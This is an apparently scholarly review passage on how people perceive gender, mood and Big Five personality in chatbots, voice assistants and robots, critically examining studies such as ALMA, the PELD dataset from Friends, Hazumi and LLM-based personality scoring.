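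Asking for a name is less direct, but most human first names are gendered, so it is close to a forced choice between male and female. The most popular name was "Chad", perhaps because it sounds like "ChatGPT". When Wong and Kim removed all names beginning with "Ch", 78 per cent of the remaining gendered names were male. Ten of 12 people called Vanderlyn and colleagues' impersonal chatbot male, which is about the share Wong and Kim found for ChatGPT. The same tendency to assume a chatbot is male could explain this result, and the impersonal style may have contributed nothing.

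Offering a midpoint does not solve the problem if the instructions make people look for gender. Fadaei and colleagues told participants at the start to assess the chatbot's gender. When the prompt asked for a "neither masculine nor feminine" performance, the average rating was 2.73 on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), slightly on the masculine side of 3. The prompt also mentioned gender, so this rating is not a baseline for ordinary use.

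The gender that users attribute to a system can also depend on their own. Women rated the models as slightly more masculine than men did at the intermediate prompt levels. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) likewise reports that men heard the voice assistants as more feminine than women did.

Researchers can study the gender users attribute to a dialogue system without asking them, by counting the pronouns they use for it. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) did this with online reviews and forum posts. Up to 76.5 per cent of references to Alexa and more than 81 per cent of references to Siri used "her". Most references to Google Assistant, which has no human name, used "it". But "she" may only reflect the name Alexa, and the method misses people who use no pronoun. In a study by Fortunati and colleagues, half the participants talked about Alexa without any gender-specific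 language, and another 15 per cent used neutral forms such as "they".

Pronoun counts are even harder to interpret in languages with grammatical gender. A German speaker would normally refer to *der Chatbot* as "he" and *die KI* ("the AI") as "she", because the pronoun matches the noun's gender. Japanese raises a different problem because its words for "I" can suggest the speaker's gender. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) found that changing ChatGPT's first-person pronoun changed the gender people perceived. Even a form of *watashi* meant to avoid gender seemed somewhat feminine, possibly because it sounded polite.

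Grammar probably does not fully explain the male default. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* reports an association between abstraction and maleness in nine languages, only some of which mark gender grammatically, though its largest analyses are in English.

### Voices designed to sound neutral

Pitch and vocal tract resonances both affect which gender listeners attribute to a voice. Men's speaking voices average about 100 to 120 hertz and women's about 200 to 220, and listeners tend to find voices between 145 and 165 hertz ambiguous. In *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) adjusted pitch and resonance in one synthetic German voice to make a male, a female and an ambiguous version. They called the assistant Kim, a name used for either sex in German. Each of 343 people heard one version talk about airplanes, penguins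 or love.

About 90 per cent of listeners placed the male and female voices at the correct end of a five-point scale. For the ambiguous voice, 46 per cent chose the male side, 34 per cent the female side and 20 per cent the midpoint. Its average rating was 2.82, close to the neutral value of 3, even though most listeners heard a gender. The producers of Q, another voice designed to be ambiguous, reported a similar split, with half of 4,500 listeners finding it ambiguous and the rest divided equally between male and female.

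Mooshammer and Etzrodt recommend graded scales because a choice between male, female and ambiguous would miss slight leanings, but a graded scale may also encourage people to report a leaning they hardly notice. More than half of those who heard the ambiguous voice chose "rather male" or "rather female", and a quarter chose either end of the scale. The midpoint meant both "neither" and "I cannot judge", so some of the 20 per cent who chose it may have been unsure.

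The topic did not significantly affect the ambiguous voice's perceived gender, but people who considered the topic feminine tended to hear a more feminine voice. Mooshammer and Etzrodt interpret this as an effect of context. The influence could also run the other way, because the same people rated both the topic and the voice, and hearing a woman talk about penguins might make penguins seem a more feminine subject.

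In the 2023 experiment on voice assistants, listeners found a gender-ambiguous voice more robotic than a male or female one. Designers who remove gender from a voice may therefore make it sound more artificial.

### How perceived gender affects trait ratings

To test whether gender changes trait ratings, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only the gender. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) did this with computer voices in *Are Machines Gender Neutral?*, removing all other gender cues. They tested 40 people for three stereotypes and found all three. For example, participants considered a female-voiced computer more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and a male-voiced one more knowledgeable about computers. The finding added support for the social-actors paradigm.

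Jones and Zellou (2024), in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, tested the idea again with modern synthetic voices and did not find the effect. Their 85 students learned facts about the same two subjects from a "TutorBot". The voice's gender did not significantly affect ratings of competence, knowledge, likability or helpfulness, but the students did rate voices with a Spanish accent as less competent.

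The experiment was a weaker test of the stereotype about subjects, though, because each student heard a female voice teach one subject and a male voice teach the other. To see whether a voice suited a subject, the researchers had to compare different students. The competence and helpfulness ratings differed in the direction Nass and colleagues had found, but not significantly.

Other studies find a clearer effect on warmth than on competence. Mooshammer and Etzrodt had listeners rate their three voices from 1 to 5 on expressivity (warmth and concern for others) and instrumentality (competence and a focus on tasks).

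| Voice | Expressivity | Instrumentality |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 2.47 | 3.25 |
| Ambiguous | 2.28 | 2.97 |
| Male | 2.05 | 3.21 |

The female voice seemed significantly warmer than the male one but no less competent. Jung's experiment on chatbot profiles had a similar result. The profiles combined female, male and androgynous names and pictures with metaphors, which are short descriptions that liken a chatbot to a familiar kind of character. The metaphors affected both perceived warmth and competence, but gender affected only warmth. However, Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg found in 2020 that people rated a female-voiced assistant as more likable but less competent than a male-voiced one, so the evidence on competence is mixed.

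Perceived gender can also influence which trait people mention. The researcher Ashley Martin told Stanford's business school that people said male voice assistants "got things done" and called female ones "helpful". On a Big Five questionnaire, getting things done would count towards conscientiousness and helpfulness towards agreeableness. Gender labels also affect behaviour. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 400 people exploited AI partners labelled female and distrusted those labelled male, about as much as they did human partners with the same labels.

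None of these experiments collected Big Five ratings, but their results allow a rough estimate for agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth. The female and male voices differed in expressivity by 0.42 points, or about 10 per cent of the scale. In Heppner and colleagues' experiment, friendly phrases raised a chatbot's agreeableness by about 16 per cent of its agreeableness scale. If agreeableness responds to gender as expressivity does, switching from a male to a female voice could have about two thirds of the effect of friendlier wording.

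The effect of perceived gender on agreeableness ratings is probably smaller in text, where friendly wording may itself make a system seem more female. If an empathetic prompt led 30 per cent of users to think of a chatbot as female instead of male, and this added 0.42 points to each of their ratings, the average agreeableness score would rise by only 0.13 points. Any increase beyond that would have another cause, most likely the wording itself.

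The questionnaire's instructions could push the score in the opposite direction. Someone who applied IPIP's same-sex comparison to a female-sounding assistant would compare it with women. If they think women are generally kinder than men, they might rate it as less agreeable than a male-sounding assistant that used the same words.

Researchers can measure these effects by presenting each version of a system as male, as female and without an explicit gender, and by asking about gender only after participants rate the system's traits. Völkel and colleagues' three chatbots all had women's names, so their experiment cannot show whether the same messages would have seemed equally extraverted from a chatbot with a man's name.

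## Personality, mood and emotion in affective computing

Researchers in affective computing distinguish emotions, moods and traits partly by how long they last. An emotion is brief and about something, such as anger at an insult. A mood lasts longer and has no particular object. A trait, such as agreeableness, lasts for years in people. If a user shouts at a virtual receptionist, it might answer angrily (emotion), stay curt for several minutes (mood) and still be friendly on most days (trait).

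Many affective agents use the Big Five to link personality, mood and emotion. The designer gives the agent trait scores, which determine its default mood. Events then trigger emotions, the emotions shift the mood away from its default, and in some systems the mood changes how strongly the agent reacts to the next event.

### Pleasure, arousal and dominance

A program must represent moods as numbers to calculate with them, and many agents use the three axes described by Mehrabian (1996) in *Pleasure-Arousal-Dominance*. Pleasure runs from negative to positive feeling. Arousal is how alert and active someone is, from sleep to strenuous exercise. Dominance is the feeling of having control over one's surroundings. The axes come from work by the psychologist Charles Osgood and others, who found that people's judgements of concepts, paintings and sonar signals varied along the same three dimensions.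 Splitting each axis at its midpoint gives eight moods, in four pairs of opposites.

| Pleasure | Arousal | Dominance | Mood | Opposite on all three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Exuberant | Bored |
| High | High | Low | Dependent | Disdainful |
| High | Low | High | Relaxed | Anxious |
| High | Low | Low | Docile | Hostile |

The third axis, dominance, is needed to tell anger from fear. In *ALMA* (Gebhard, 2005), which describes a program that simulates the feelings of virtual characters, anger has pleasure, arousal and dominance values of −.51, .59 and .25, and fear has −.64, .60 and −.43. The two emotions are almost the same in pleasure and arousal, but an angry character feels in control and a frightened one does not. Some newer systems leave dominance out. The crowd simulation in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) gives each language-model agent five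 fixed trait scores, a changing position on pleasure and arousal, and a written memory of the last six events. Angry and frightened agents should behave very differently in a crowd, but they would have nearly the same position, so only the memory or the rest of the prompt could distinguish them.

Mehrabian also uses the three axes to describe temperament, which he defines as a person's average emotional state across a representative sample of everyday situations.

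### From Big Five scores to a default mood

Affective agents take a shortcut from another paper of the same year, Mehrabian's *Analysis of the Big-five Personality Factors*. In that study, 72 volunteers rated themselves on 100 adjectives for the Big Five and filled in three temperament questionnaires. Mehrabian averaged the resulting correlations with those from an earlier sample of 138 students and fitted these equations:

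pleasure = .59 agreeableness + .21 extraversion + .19 stability

arousability = .30 agreeableness + .15 openness − .57 stability

dominance = .60 extraversion − .32 agreeableness + .25 openness + .17 conscientiousness

Stability here means emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, and Mehrabian calls openness "sophistication". Suppose an agent scores .8 for extraversion and .5 for agreeableness, on a scale from −1 to 1, and zero for the other traits. Its pleasure is .59 × .5 + .21 × .8 = .46, its arousal is .30 × .5 = .15, and its dominance is .60 × .8 − .32 × .5 = .32. All three are positive, so the agent's default mood is exuberant.

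The equations entered affective computing with an error, because Gebhard prints "neuroticism" where Mehrabian has stability without reversing the signs. The next table shows the result when the same agent is also fairly neurotic.

| Agent | Pleasure | Arousal | Dominance | Default mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism 0 | .46 | .15 | .32 | Exuberant |
| Neuroticism .6, Mehrabian's equations | .35 | .49 | .32 | Exuberant |
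| Neuroticism .6, ALMA's version | .58 | −.19 | .32 | Relaxed |

In ALMA's version, making the agent more neurotic makes it happier and calmer. This sign error also affects Gebhard's own example, a virtual teacher called Valerie with a neuroticism score of .4. Her published default mood is relaxed, with an arousal of −.08, but correcting the sign would raise her arousal to .38 and make her default mood exuberant. A designer can cancel the error by entering emotional stability scores as neuroticism. Twenty years later, *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeats the same version of the equations.

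### How ALMA works

ALMA stands for "A Layered Model of Affect", and its layers are emotion, mood and personality. After the designer sets a character's traits, the program updates the character's emotions and mood every half second.

1. It appraises what has just happened, using rules written for that character. If the virtual student Sven attacks Valerie verbally, for example, her rules count this as an unwelcome event and a blameworthy act.
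2. The appraisal produces one or more of 24 emotions. Their strength depends partly on the character's traits, and they fade within about a minute.
3. The program places all active emotions on the three axes and finds their centre.
4. It pulls the current mood towards that centre. If the mood has already passed the centre, the program pushes it further in the same direction, so repeated frights can turn slight anxiety into strong anxiety.
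5. Meanwhile, the mood drifts back towards its default, which takes up to 20 minutes.

Sustained emotion takes about ten minutes to move a mood from the middle of one region to the middle of another, so a burst of anger that fades within a minute moves it at most about a tenth of the way.

Gebhard's group used ALMA in a virtual lesson on the life and death of stars, in which a virtual teacher, Valerie, taught a human student and a virtual one, Sven. The characters' lines were scripted, and each character's mood determined which ones were used. Valerie explained a wrong answer in detail when she was relaxed, but briefly or not at all when she was bored. In one example, Sven was slightly hostile at first and answered rarely and rudely, but Valerie's encouragement made him exuberant and increasingly friendly.

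In the 2005 version, mood had no effect on the strength of new emotions, which Gebhard listed as a weakness. *Are Computer-Generated Emotions and Moods Plausible to Humans?* (Gebhard and Kipp, 2006) describes a version that corrects this. The program runs the trait equations in reverse to turn the current mood into temporary trait values, adds these to the character's own, and uses the result to set the strength of the next emotion. A character in an exuberant mood then feels more joy at good news and less distress at bad news. This works as a programming device, but it makes the character's effective personality change with its mood.

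Gebhard and Kipp asked 33 people to judge whether ALMA's emotions and moods were plausible. Participants read short dialogues along with written descriptions of the feelings ALMA had generated. In one dialogue, Bruno assures Anne that she will pass her exam, and ALMA generated hope for Anne and pride for Bruno. Participants rated the results as plausible, according to *What is ALMA?*, a project page by DFKI, the German research centre that developed the program. But people had already labelled each line with its intention, such as "encourage", so ALMA did not have to work out what the speaker meant. Participants also judged whether a feeling suited a dialogue, which does not test whether a default mood suits a set of Big Five scores.

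The emotions' coordinates are also uncertain. Only some of the 24 emotions had published values, and the developers estimated the rest from similar emotions. They placed distress in the region of boredom in their 2005 table but in the region of hostility in their 2006 table. The same bad news would therefore push a character's mood in different directions in the two versions.

### Human self-reports as machine settings

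Even with the sign corrected, ALMA uses Mehrabian's second equation to set the agent's resting level of arousal, whereas in his data it predicts arousability, which is how easily complex or unexpected events arouse someone and how slowly the person calms down afterwards. A neurotic agent would match the human data more closely if events changed its mood more and it recovered more slowly, even if it started out calm.

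Mehrabian's scores are standardised, so zero on pleasure is the average for the sample, and a person who scores zero may be fairly cheerful. In ALMA, however, zero means neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

The equations also describe averages. People with the same traits can still differ, but two ALMA characters with the same trait scores always have the same default mood. In the sample of 72, Big Five scores accounted for about 62 per cent of the variance in pleasure, 45 per cent in arousability and 72 per cent in dominance. These figures are high partly because the same people filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting. ALMA also loses much of what the traits mean by reducing five scores to three. Conscientiousness appears only in the equation for dominance, so making an agent careless instead of careful would change its default mood only by weakening its feeling of control.

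The equations can still be useful for writing characters, since a writer can make a kind person cheerful without statistical evidence. But researchers who find that agreeable ALMA characters are happier have only recovered the coefficient of .59 that the designers put in. To show that the Big Five is worth including, they would have to ask viewers whether these characters are more believable than ones whose default mood a designer chose directly.

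### Learning mood changes from *Friends*

In *Personality-affected Emotion Generation in Dialog Systems*, Wen, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on dialogue instead of relying on fixed coefficients. The model predicts which emotion a speaker will express next, given the conversation so far and the speaker's personality. Their dataset, PELD (Personality EmotionLines Dataset), contains 6,527 three-line exchanges from the television series *Friends*, in which the same character speaks the first and third lines. Each line has one of seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral.

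The personality scores came from earlier researchers' annotations of 711 dialogues. Wen and colleagues averaged them for each of the six main characters.

| Character | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler | .65 | .38 | .39 | .58 | .48 |
| Joey | .57 | .61 | .30 | .55 | .46 |
| Monica | .71 | .46 | .46 | .66 | .51 |
| Phoebe | .60 | .48 | .31 | .46 | .56 |
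| Rachel | .64 | .35 | .52 | .55 | .47 |
| Ross | .72 | .49 | .60 | .53 | .36 |

The model starts from the mood of the character's first line. It converts the character's traits into three weights with ALMA's version of the equations, including the neuroticism error, and a trained layer then adjusts these weights. BERT, an older language model that turns text into numbers, encodes the first two lines. The model combines this encoding with the lines' emotion labels and with ratings of individual words to estimate how much the mood changes. On each axis,

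new mood = old mood + personality weight × change.

Finally, the model uses the new mood, the personality scores and the text to predict the emotion of the third line.

Wen and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's predictions of an emotion that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Macro F1 weights all seven emotions equally, while weighted F1 gives more weight to common ones. The table shows averages over ten runs.

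| Model | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | .242 | .375 |
| BERT with personality scores | .254 | .349 |
| BERT with mood changes, without personality | .247 | .368 |
| Full model | .269 | .392 |

Wen and colleagues report relative improvements over BERT alone of 13 per cent in macro F1 and 5 per cent in weighted F1. The gains calculated from the scores in the table are slightly smaller, about 11 and 4.5 per cent. In absolute terms, macro F1 rose by 2.7 points and weighted F1 by 1.7 points on a scale of 100. All the models did better than a program that always answered "neutral", which would have a macro F1 of about .09 and a weighted F1 of about .25, but even the best model is often wrong.

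About 60 per cent of the total gain across the seven emotions comes from disgust, whose F1 score rose from .012 to .167. Disgust is so rare that a test set of 653 exchanges would contain only about 14 cases. The best test of whether personality helps is to compare the full model with the one that has mood changes but no personality. The full model was significantly better on weighted F1 but not on macro F1 (p = .39). Simply adding the trait scores to BERT lowered weighted F1.

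The mood formula also fixes whether a given character's pleasure rises or falls, so the conversation can affect only how far it moves. This is because the model forces the estimated change to be positive on every axis, and the personality weight depends only on who is speaking. If Joey's weight is positive, both a compliment and an insult increase his pleasure at this step. The last step can still predict anger because it also uses the text itself, but the mood calculation can hardly be a realistic account of how Joey's feelings change.

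A mood in PELD is closer to an emotion, because it is just the broad category of the emotion in a single line of dialogue. Joy and surprise count as one mood, anger, disgust and fear as another, and sadness as a third. None of the seven emotions is both pleasant and calm, so no line in PELD has a relaxed mood.

### Trait scores of fictional characters

Joey, a sociable actor in *Friends*, scores lowest of the six main characters on extraversion and highest on conscientiousness, which may surprise viewers. The annotators judged each dialogue separately, and Wen and colleagues note that a character can show different sides of their personality in different scenes. An annotator who reads a scene in which Joey sulks may well mark him as introverted. Averaging over many scenes reduces this problem only if the scenes are a fair sample of his behavior, which they may not be because scriptwriters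 choose funny situations.

The dataset has thousands of exchanges but only six personalities, so each set of trait scores identifies a single character. The model may have learned how Joey talks without learning anything about people who share his traits. Wen and colleagues found that more conscientious speakers tended to become more positive during an exchange, but with six characters, the reason may simply be that Joey, who has the highest conscientiousness score, is cheerful. Wen and colleagues caution that scriptwriters designed these personalities and that results from a single dataset have limits.

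Two further tests would show whether the Big Five scores contribute anything. In one, researchers would replace the scores with the characters' names. If the model did equally well, the traits added nothing. In the other, they would train the model on five characters and test it on the sixth, whose scores would be its only information about that person. Similar problems affect programs that score personality automatically, because these also learn from labels that people assign to text or speech.

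### A robot with an anxious manner

Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience*, studied how a robot's personality affects its users' feelings. They first showed 50 people a 15-second video of NAO, a small humanoid robot, introducing itself as a restaurant greeter. On a 20-item Big Five questionnaire, viewers rated the robot high in conscientiousness and low in neuroticism and imagination. The researchers used this profile as the baseline and made two variants, one high in extraversion and one high in neuroticism.

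GPT-4o wrote the robot's lines, using a backstory for each personality and a note on speaking style. For neuroticism, the note was to "struggle to speak fluently", so the robot said things like "I'm, um, grateful for the support". In the main experiment, 66 people each did three well-being exercises, such as naming three good things in their lives, with one version of the robot. The robot did the exercises too, as a partner.

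Participants noticed the intended differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the extraverted robot .71 for extraversion and the baseline robot .56. They rated the neurotic robot .40 for neuroticism and the baseline robot .24, so even the "high neuroticism" version fell below the midpoint of the scale. They also rated the neurotic robot significantly less conscientious than the baseline robot, although the researchers had not meant to change that trait.

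Participants rated their feelings before and after the exercises on scales similar to Mehrabian's three axes, with "valence" in place of pleasure and "control" in place of dominance.

| Participants' own feelings, before → after | Baseline robot | Neurotic robot | Extraverted robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 5.55 → 4.95 | 5.22 → 5.65 | 5.33 → 6.05 |
| Arousal | 4.77 → 4.68 | 4.22 → 4.91 | 4.24 → 5.57 |
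| Control | 5.36 → 4.95 | 5.04 → 5.52 | 4.67 → 5.71 |

All three ratings rose significantly with the neurotic and extraverted robots, but none changed significantly with the baseline robot. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the anxious robot seemed more human, which may have led people to take the exercises more seriously. One participant said it was like "a person who was trying to get by in the world". However, the baseline group started with the highest average on all three scales, so chance differences between the groups may explain part of the contrast. The extraverted robot gave the best overall experience, and people enjoyed the neurotic robot no more than the baseline one.

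Among the 21 participants who met the extraverted robot, those who were less extraverted gained more confidence that they could improve their mental health. This fits the idea that people benefit from a partner unlike themselves, but the sample was small.

The experiment measured the robot's perceived traits and the participants' moods, but not the robot's perceived mood. A robot that says "um" may seem anxious by nature, nervous about this particular meeting, or simply bad at speaking. Participants could report only the first impression on the questionnaire. Yamamoto and Komatani's spoken-dialogue experiment has the same ambiguity, because its cues for neuroticism (hesitant fillers and uneven speed) could equally be signs of passing nervousness. Gebhard and Kipp asked about mood, but their participants read about it and never saw or heard an agent express it.

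### One irritable reply

Suppose a support chatbot tells a customer, "I already explained that." The customer might conclude that the chatbot is in a bad mood, that it has a neurotic or disagreeable character, or that a fault made it misread the question. These explanations lead to different predictions. A bad mood should pass, and something earlier in the conversation probably caused it. A neurotic or disagreeable character should also show in conversations on other days. A fault should recur under the same technical conditions, however polite the customer is. The customer cannot check any of these predictions after one short session.

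A questionnaire filled in at that point turns the single impression into a trait score. An item such as "Worries a lot" concerns how often something happens, so someone who has seen one worried reply has to guess. The resulting score could be misleading. People who met Sven at the start of the lesson would probably call him disagreeable, while people who met him after Valerie's encouragement would probably call him friendly, even though his trait settings never changed. Many experiments are too short to avoid this problem. Rahman and Desai's participants, for example, talked to their travel assistant for ten minutes at most, which is about how long an ALMA character needs to change from one mood to another.

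A language model's bad mood can carry over to the next conversation only if a developer stores it. Within a conversation, the model's irritable replies become part of its input and can lead it to continue in the same tone. Persona prompts often specify only lasting characteristics. A profile card in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) lists Big Five scores, values, motivations and attitudes to risk, and bases its guidance on emotional expression on the neuroticism score. Although neurotic people become upset more easily than others, they are not upset all the time. Such a prompt can nonetheless make a model sound nervous in every reply, whatever has happened.

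Researchers can separate state from trait more easily in an artificial agent than in a person, because they can set its default mood and its current mood independently. They could give an agent a relaxed default for half the participants and a hostile one for the other half, then have someone praise or insult it just before each session. Participants would rate how the agent seems now and how they think it usually is. If the insult lowered both ratings equally, participants would be mistaking the agent's mood for its character. Repeating the sessions over several days would show how many meetings people need before their ratings follow the default. Researchers could also simulate a network error that makes the agent repeat an answer, and see whether participants rate it as less agreeable.

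## Scoring personality automatically from speech and text

A program that scores personality automatically has to infer a lasting trait from a small sample of behaviour. Researchers first built such programs to learn about people, for example so that a dialogue system could adapt to its user. They now use similar tools to rate the dialogue systems themselves.

### What the training label decides

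*Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality* (Mairesse, Walker and colleagues, 2007) describes the classic method. Researchers collect speech or writing from many people, along with a personality rating for each person. They measure features of each sample, such as speech rate, pauses or the share of negative-emotion words. A statistical model learns which features go with which ratings, and the researchers test it on people whose data was not used in training. With a language model, they can supply the text directly instead of measuring features.

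The meaning of a personality score depends on the label, which is the rating the model learns to reproduce. An extraversion score of 4 predicts how a speaker would describe themselves if the labels are speakers' own BFI answers, but how they would strike a stranger if the labels are the impressions of strangers who heard the recording. Two models trained on these different labels could therefore give the same speaker different scores and both be right.

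Observers' impressions of personality are much easier to predict from language than self-reports are. Koutsoumpis et al. (2022) combined 31 samples with 85,724 people in a meta-analysis of word use and personality. Counts of words in 52 categories explained, on average, 5.1 per cent of the variance in self-reported traits but 38.5 per cent in observer-reported traits. Mairesse and colleagues also found that models trained on observers' ratings did better than those trained on self-reports.

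One reason is that observers in such studies often have little more than the words or recording that the program receives. Speakers rate themselves from years of experience, most of which never comes up in the sample. Observers can also rely on the wrong cues. Mairesse and colleagues cite a study by Gill and Oberlander in which neurotic writers used more concrete and common words, but observers' ratings of neuroticism correlated negatively with the writers' own. In the meta-analysis, only 20 of the 260 possible links between a kind of word and a trait held for both self-reports and observers' reports.

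General self-flattery does not explain the gap. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, found almost no difference between people's average self-ratings and the average ratings others gave them. The two sets of ratings can still correlate weakly, since some people may rate themselves higher than others do and some lower.

An, Levitan and colleagues write in *Automatically classifying self-rated personality scores from speech* that most earlier successes with speech relied on outside listeners' judgements. *Analysis and Modeling of Self-Reported and Observer-Reported Personality Scores* calls it unclear whether self-reports or observers' ratings are preferable as labels. The answer probably depends on the purpose. Listeners' impressions are the right label for a program that predicts how a voice assistant will come across, but a program that adapts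 to its user's lasting preferences needs self-reports or ratings by people who know the user well.

### Participants and annotators in the Hazumi corpus

The Hazumi corpus of Japanese conversations shows how far people's ratings of their own personality can differ from outside annotators' ratings. *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators* (Komatani, Takeda and Okada, 2023) covers 13,226 exchanges from 155 participants. Each participant chatted for 15 to 20 minutes with a virtual agent about subjects such as travel and films, while a hidden operator chose the agent's lines. Participants then rated their own personality on a Japanese version of the TIPI. Five outside annotators watched the video and rated the participant on the same questionnaire.

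| Trait | Agreement among the five annotators (alpha, range over four recording rounds) | Correlation between participants' own scores and annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .84–.91 | .49 |
| Openness | .70–.88 | .21 |
| Conscientiousness | .56–.66 | .16 |
| Neuroticism | .60–.70 | .15 |
| Agreeableness | .76–.84 | .06 |

The correlations in the last column average .21, compared with .55 between self-ratings and peer ratings in the community sample that John and colleagues reanalysed. Extraversion has the highest correlation in both studies. Komatani and colleagues point out that people have little opportunity to reveal neuroticism in a friendly chat.

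For agreeableness, the annotators largely agreed with one another, but their average scores barely correlated with the participants' own (r = .06). The TIPI's low reliability cannot explain this. Even if the participants' scores had a reliability of only .40 and the annotators' average had one of .80, correcting for both would raise the correlation to only .11. A program that reproduced the annotators' scores perfectly would therefore barely predict how agreeable the participants considered themselves.

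The annotators seem to have judged agreeableness largely by how well the conversation went. Their agreeableness ratings correlated .68 with their rapport ratings, which came from an 18-item questionnaire on whether the dialogue was, for example, boring or friendly. A single dimension accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the annotators' rapport answers and 48 per cent in the participants' own. Komatani and colleagues conclude that outsiders rely on a simple positive or negative impression. The gap between the two percentages is probably exaggerated, because they averaged the five annotators' answers first, which removes individual quirks and makes a single dimension account for more of the variation.

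Individual raters can also disagree a good deal even when alpha is high. With five raters, an alpha of .80 implies an average correlation of only about .44 between pairs. Labels from one annotator per speaker would be much noisier than labels averaged over five.

### Laughter, interruptions and turns

Speech contains cues that a transcript leaves out. In *PersonaTAB*, Inoue, Wang and Li (2025) tried to describe some of them in writing for a language model. They used software to transcribe 95 12-minute telephone conversations, detect laughter and mark who spoke when. GPT-4o sorted the listener's interjections into emotional reactions such as "wow", signs of understanding such as "I see", and failed attempts to interrupt. For each speaker, GPT-4o then received 20 sample turns, the mix of emotions in their words, and descriptions such as "Talking time per turn: Very Short". It rated how well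 each Big Five trait fitted the speaker, and the researchers averaged five of these ratings for each trait.

These scores correlated between .12 (neuroticism) and .29 (extraversion) with labels from people who had listened to 90 seconds of dialogue. The average correlation was .18, higher than for three older text-based programs but still low for a task that only required predicting impressions. With the 20 sample turns alone, the average was .17. Adding the laughter, timing and emotion labels raised it by less than .02, so the model relied mostly on the words.

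### Language models and real interviews

The hardest test of language models as personality raters compares their scores with people's self-reported scores. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interviews in which American adults talked about their day and about recent good and bad experiences. Participants filled in the BFI-10 in the same session, and 518 gave complete answers. GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model then estimated each person's scores from the interview transcript.

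The highest correlation for any trait was .25, for GPT-4.1 Mini on conscientiousness, so the model explained about 6 per cent of the variance. The highest correlation for a single item was .27, on "tends to be lazy". Every model's estimates for "is outgoing, sociable" correlated negatively with people's answers. The models also gave too many moderate and high trait scores, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

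Nevertheless, the scores were very consistent. When GPT-4.1 Mini scored 50 people three times, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between repeated ratings, was between .81 and 1.00 for the five traits. Agreement between different models ranged from .54 to .76. The models apparently interpreted interviews similarly, but their interpretations had little to do with how the speakers saw themselves.

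Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models mistake passing states for traits. For example, one participant described a week full of recruitment events and time with friends, and a model scored their extraversion at 4.5, while the participant's own score was 2.0.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps before answering, did not reliably improve accuracy, and it lowered agreement between models to between .11 and .34. But the study's preprint, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), includes both trait prompts, and the supposedly direct one contains the same three reasoning steps. If the final study used these prompts, it compared two slightly different wordings of one method. The drop in agreement would then suggest that the results are sensitive to wording, and would be little evidence about the effect of reasoning.

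Longer text helped only up to a point. With the first 100 words of an interview, most of GPT-4.1 Mini's correlations were below .06. With the first 1,000 words, they were highest for every trait, reaching .22 for agreeableness. Full transcripts, which averaged almost 3,000 words, gave lower correlations and larger errors for several traits. This may be because a longer account of one eventful week gives the model more material to misinterpret.

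The researchers may have made the task harder by removing stopwords (very common words) from the transcripts. They used a standard software package whose English list includes "I" and "not", so "I am not lazy" would become "lazy". If the models received this cleaned text, they lost negations and first-person pronouns, which neurotic people tend to use more. The study also had no human raters, so it cannot show whether people could have done better. In Hazumi, strangers who watched a whole conversation reached only .16 for conscientiousness.

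Other studies are more encouraging. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), by Aidan Wright and colleagues, used language models to score personality from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched participants' self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who knew them. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the scores also predicted people's stress and social behaviour. The results may be better because an open-ended diary reveals more of a person's usual habits than questions about particular events, but the studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

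How people are questioned and how models are trained probably matter too. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 conducted the personality interview itself, and its scores correlated at up to .44 with standard measures. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, models customised for the task agreed best with self-reports, and language models given no examples did worst.

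### Language models as judges of dialogue systems

Researchers also use language models, called LLM judges, to score the personality in text that other language models write. The usual aim is to estimate a dialogue system's perceived personality.

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to study how the setting changes a trait's expression. They call their approach interactionist, after the psychological view that behaviour depends on both traits and the situation. GPT-5.2 played an agent with one of six personality prompts (one for a high level of each trait and one that specified no trait). The agent was a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer, and its prompt asked for an emotional style, a rational style or neither. For each of the 54 combinations, they generated 20 ten-turn dialogues in English and 20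 in Japanese.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every agent from 1 to 5 on the five traits, and o3-mini rescored the English dialogues. The table shows how closely the two judges' scores correlated and how much of the variation in Gemini's English scores came from each of the three parts of the prompt. The remaining variation came from combinations of those parts and from chance.

| Trait | Correlation between judges | Personality prompt | Role | Style |
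|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .76 | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | .77 | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | .82 | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | .50 | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | .90 | 68% | 8% | 5% |

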